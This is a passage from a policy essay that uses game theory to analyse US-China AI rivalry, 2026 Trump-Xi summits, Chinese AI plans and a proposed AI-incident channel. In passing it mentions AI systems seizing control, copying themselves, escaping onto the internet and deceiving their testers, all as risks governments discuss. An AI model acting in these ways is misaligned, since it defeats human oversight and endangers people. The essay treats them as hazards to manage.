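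Restrictions fit a government trying to win a prisoner's dilemma. They also fit a government in a stag hunt that fears its rival, and even one preparing to slow down, since a lead that China can't quickly close makes American restraint less dangerous. The H200 decision is harder to reconcile with the administration's language. A government convinced that whoever wins AI wins everything would be unlikely to sell its rival powerful chips for a quarter of the revenue. A government might do so if it thought the sales would keep China dependent on American technology, or if it thought the prize was smaller than it claimed in speeches.

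### What Beijing has said and done

Chinese plans contain evidence for both main accounts of China's aims. A 2017 State Council plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", a phrase that can mean AGI or simply general-purpose AI. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about putting AI to use. It aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, in areas such as industry, science and public services.

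In November, Xi similarly urged Asia-Pacific leaders to use AI to upgrade their industries. He called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth", IANS reports.

Chinese officials also speak about loss of control more readily than Trump does. A Chinese standards committee's 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework lists the risk that AI could acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from people. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said at the September summit in Washington that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity.

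If Xi believes this, China assigns a greater loss to a catastrophe than Washington does, which lowers T and moves China towards a stag hunt. But "human control" does not commit China to any specific action. A government would also have good reason to stress the danger if it wanted its rival to slow down or wanted to look responsible to other countries.

Beijing's proposals for international governance are ambiguous in the same way. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control, and opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that cut countries off from AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. These proposals would give developing countries more access and a larger voice, and would make American chip controls harder to defend. They don't limit how powerful frontier models can become, so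 China could support them sincerely and still race.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already in the public domain and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

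The draft concerns what leaves China, and a country can restrict exports whether it is speeding up or slowing down AI development at home, so the draft doesn't show which China is doing. American hawks could still take it as proof that Beijing regards AI as a strategic weapon, much as Chinese officials view American chip controls as proof that Washington does. The draft also suggests that Beijing could build the licensing system it would need to enforce an agreement against spreading dangerous models.

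### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they discussed AI only lightly, and neither side's readout explicitly mentioned technology competition, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. On 19 May, four days after the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

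Expectations were higher in September. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) observed that concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that officials had held the first AI dialogue shortly before the summit, as part of the existing trade talks. That arrangement lets negotiators exchange concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs, but a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks.

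The summit produced two commitments on AI. The governments established a dialogue on its risks and benefits, which is to meet again in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China listed these commitments seventh of eight outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has nearly the same wording but replaces "AI" with "super intelligence". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list still uses "AI".

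Neither version includes a limit on development, an inspection, or an offer by one country to stop if the other does. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" and that Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI unchanged. Analysts quoted in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) were more positive and thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

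Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised expectations again on 10 November. He wanted the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings between their systems, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they would need to work together more on new kinds of risk as the technology advanced. No American official came closer in these talks to linking more capable AI with more cooperation, but Bessent did not propose slowing down.

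The Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour and was friendly, despite the new chip restrictions. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes the consultant George Chen, who suggested that the two sides might build trust by starting with easier subjects such as farm trade. Jervis recommended small steps for much the same reason. But buying soybeans reveals almost nothing about what a government would do with a lead in AI, because even a hostile government could buy them without giving up much.

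The two sides then gave different accounts of what the leaders had settled. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no such agreement. It reports that Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and it includes nothing from Trump on the subject.

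Bessent's descriptions also varied. He spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of major military operations. The second wording would let AI act alone in smaller operations. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If the new understanding also covers conventional operations, it goes further, though no one has explained how either side would check the other's compliance.

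Both governments would want these agreements in any of the three games, because an accidental war or a runaway cyberattack would hurt a government that planned to exploit a pause as much as one that planned to observe it too. Bessent made this point when he said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

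### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Those who believe that China is racing can point to the 2017 plan, the Politburo's phrase and the ambitions of Chinese companies, such as Alibaba's plan to reach superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI and that its main problem was access to advanced chips. In their view, Beijing talks about adoption because it can't yet compete at the frontier, and it would use an American pause to catch up. NIPP's prediction that China would sign an agreement and cheat fits this view.

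The other account starts from China's policy priorities. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI throughout the economy rather than AGI. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), he and R. David Edelman discuss why the two countries have chosen different strategies. A government that prioritizes putting AI to use across the economy would give up less by accepting a limit on frontier training, because it could keep putting existing models into factories and hospitals.

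Stanford's 2025 AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures leave out much of the Chinese state's support. They are also a poor measure of intentions. Export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so lower spending doesn't show that China is unwilling to race.

Deployments are also hard to interpret. A data centre can train a frontier model one month and serve customers the next. Income from adoption pays for research, so a country whose eventual goal was superintelligence might begin with a policy much like AI Plus. How China divides its scarce chips between training and everyday use would be better evidence, but outsiders can't readily see that.

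China's response to the H200, which gave Beijing a chance to relieve its chip shortage, counts somewhat against the view that Beijing is in an all-out sprint. Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips, and judged that China was probably many years behind. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the contest within two years would presumably want every good chip it could get.

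The small number of H200s that Chinese companies bought is weak evidence. American policy on chips has changed direction several times, and a government planning for a long race might refuse to depend on a supplier that could cut it off. Beijing might also want to protect its own chipmakers. Chinese companies clearly wanted the computing power, because they were renting advanced chips abroad, which is why Washington moved to restrict remote access. The only account of the orders here comes from an American official defending his government's policy.

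The choice of game depends on what China would do if the United States stopped racing, but both sides of this dispute tend to confuse that with whether China is racing now.

| | Would match a verified American pause | Would exploit an American pause |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing for superintelligence now** | stag hunt preferences, without trust | prisoner's dilemma or deadlock preferences |
| **Concentrating on adoption now** | willing to accept limits it would barely notice | an opportunist, waiting for the leader to slow down |

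Chinese racing does not prove that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma (top left cell), nor does adoption prove that a pause would be safe (bottom right cell). In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard can have good reason to race because the leader has paused, and nothing in AI Plus rules that out.

The adoption account also makes chicken harder to rule out than the public rhetoric suggests, because building factory robots while the United States pursues superintelligence could look like giving way. But that would fit chicken only if China still wanted superintelligence and held back because it feared what would happen if both countries raced. If China is holding back because it has other goals or too few chips, it isn't playing chicken. Chinese officials haven't said that they are leaving the frontier to the Americans to avoid a disaster, and the country's leading laboratories continue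 to compete there.

### Safer without slower

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, writing for the University of Technology Sydney, accept that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing fears that slowing down would leave it further behind. They argue that the two governments can still cooperate on a narrower problem. An AI system that breaks into computers in one country could spread through shared software and supply chains to many others, so each government gains if the other contains such incidents quickly. This cooperation wouldn't require the United States to trust China, share its best models or slow its development.

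This is close to what the two governments have agreed to try. It also explains how Bessent could praise cooperation and defend the American lead in the same interview without contradicting himself.

But even narrow cooperation can contain a prisoner's dilemma. Zhang and Du point out that a laboratory that reports a failure makes everyone safer but bears the burden itself, and may reveal weaknesses to attackers. Suppose the sender of a report loses 2 through embarrassment and exposed flaws, and the receiver gains 3. If both countries report, each gains a net 1. If only one does, it loses 2 while the other gains 3, so each does better by staying silent whatever the other does.

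The arrangement could still work for two reasons. First, incidents will recur, so a country that stays silent can expect silence in return. With these numbers, honest reporting can last if the chance of another incident worth reporting is at least two thirds. Second, a warning may let the other country stop an attack that would otherwise spread back to the sender. If that benefit is worth more than 2 to the sender, reporting is the better choice whatever the other country does.

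Much therefore depends on which incidents call for an alert. A government would want its rival to know about a model that had escaped onto the internet, but it might prefer to keep quiet about one that had deceived its testers inside a laboratory, even though the deception could be the better warning of loss of control. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear after the September summit what would trigger an alert or what each side would have to disclose. By mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

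If the channel comes into use, each government will learn something from what the other chooses to report. As a signal, an embarrassing disclosure involves more sacrifice than a summit statement about human control, but far less than a pause.
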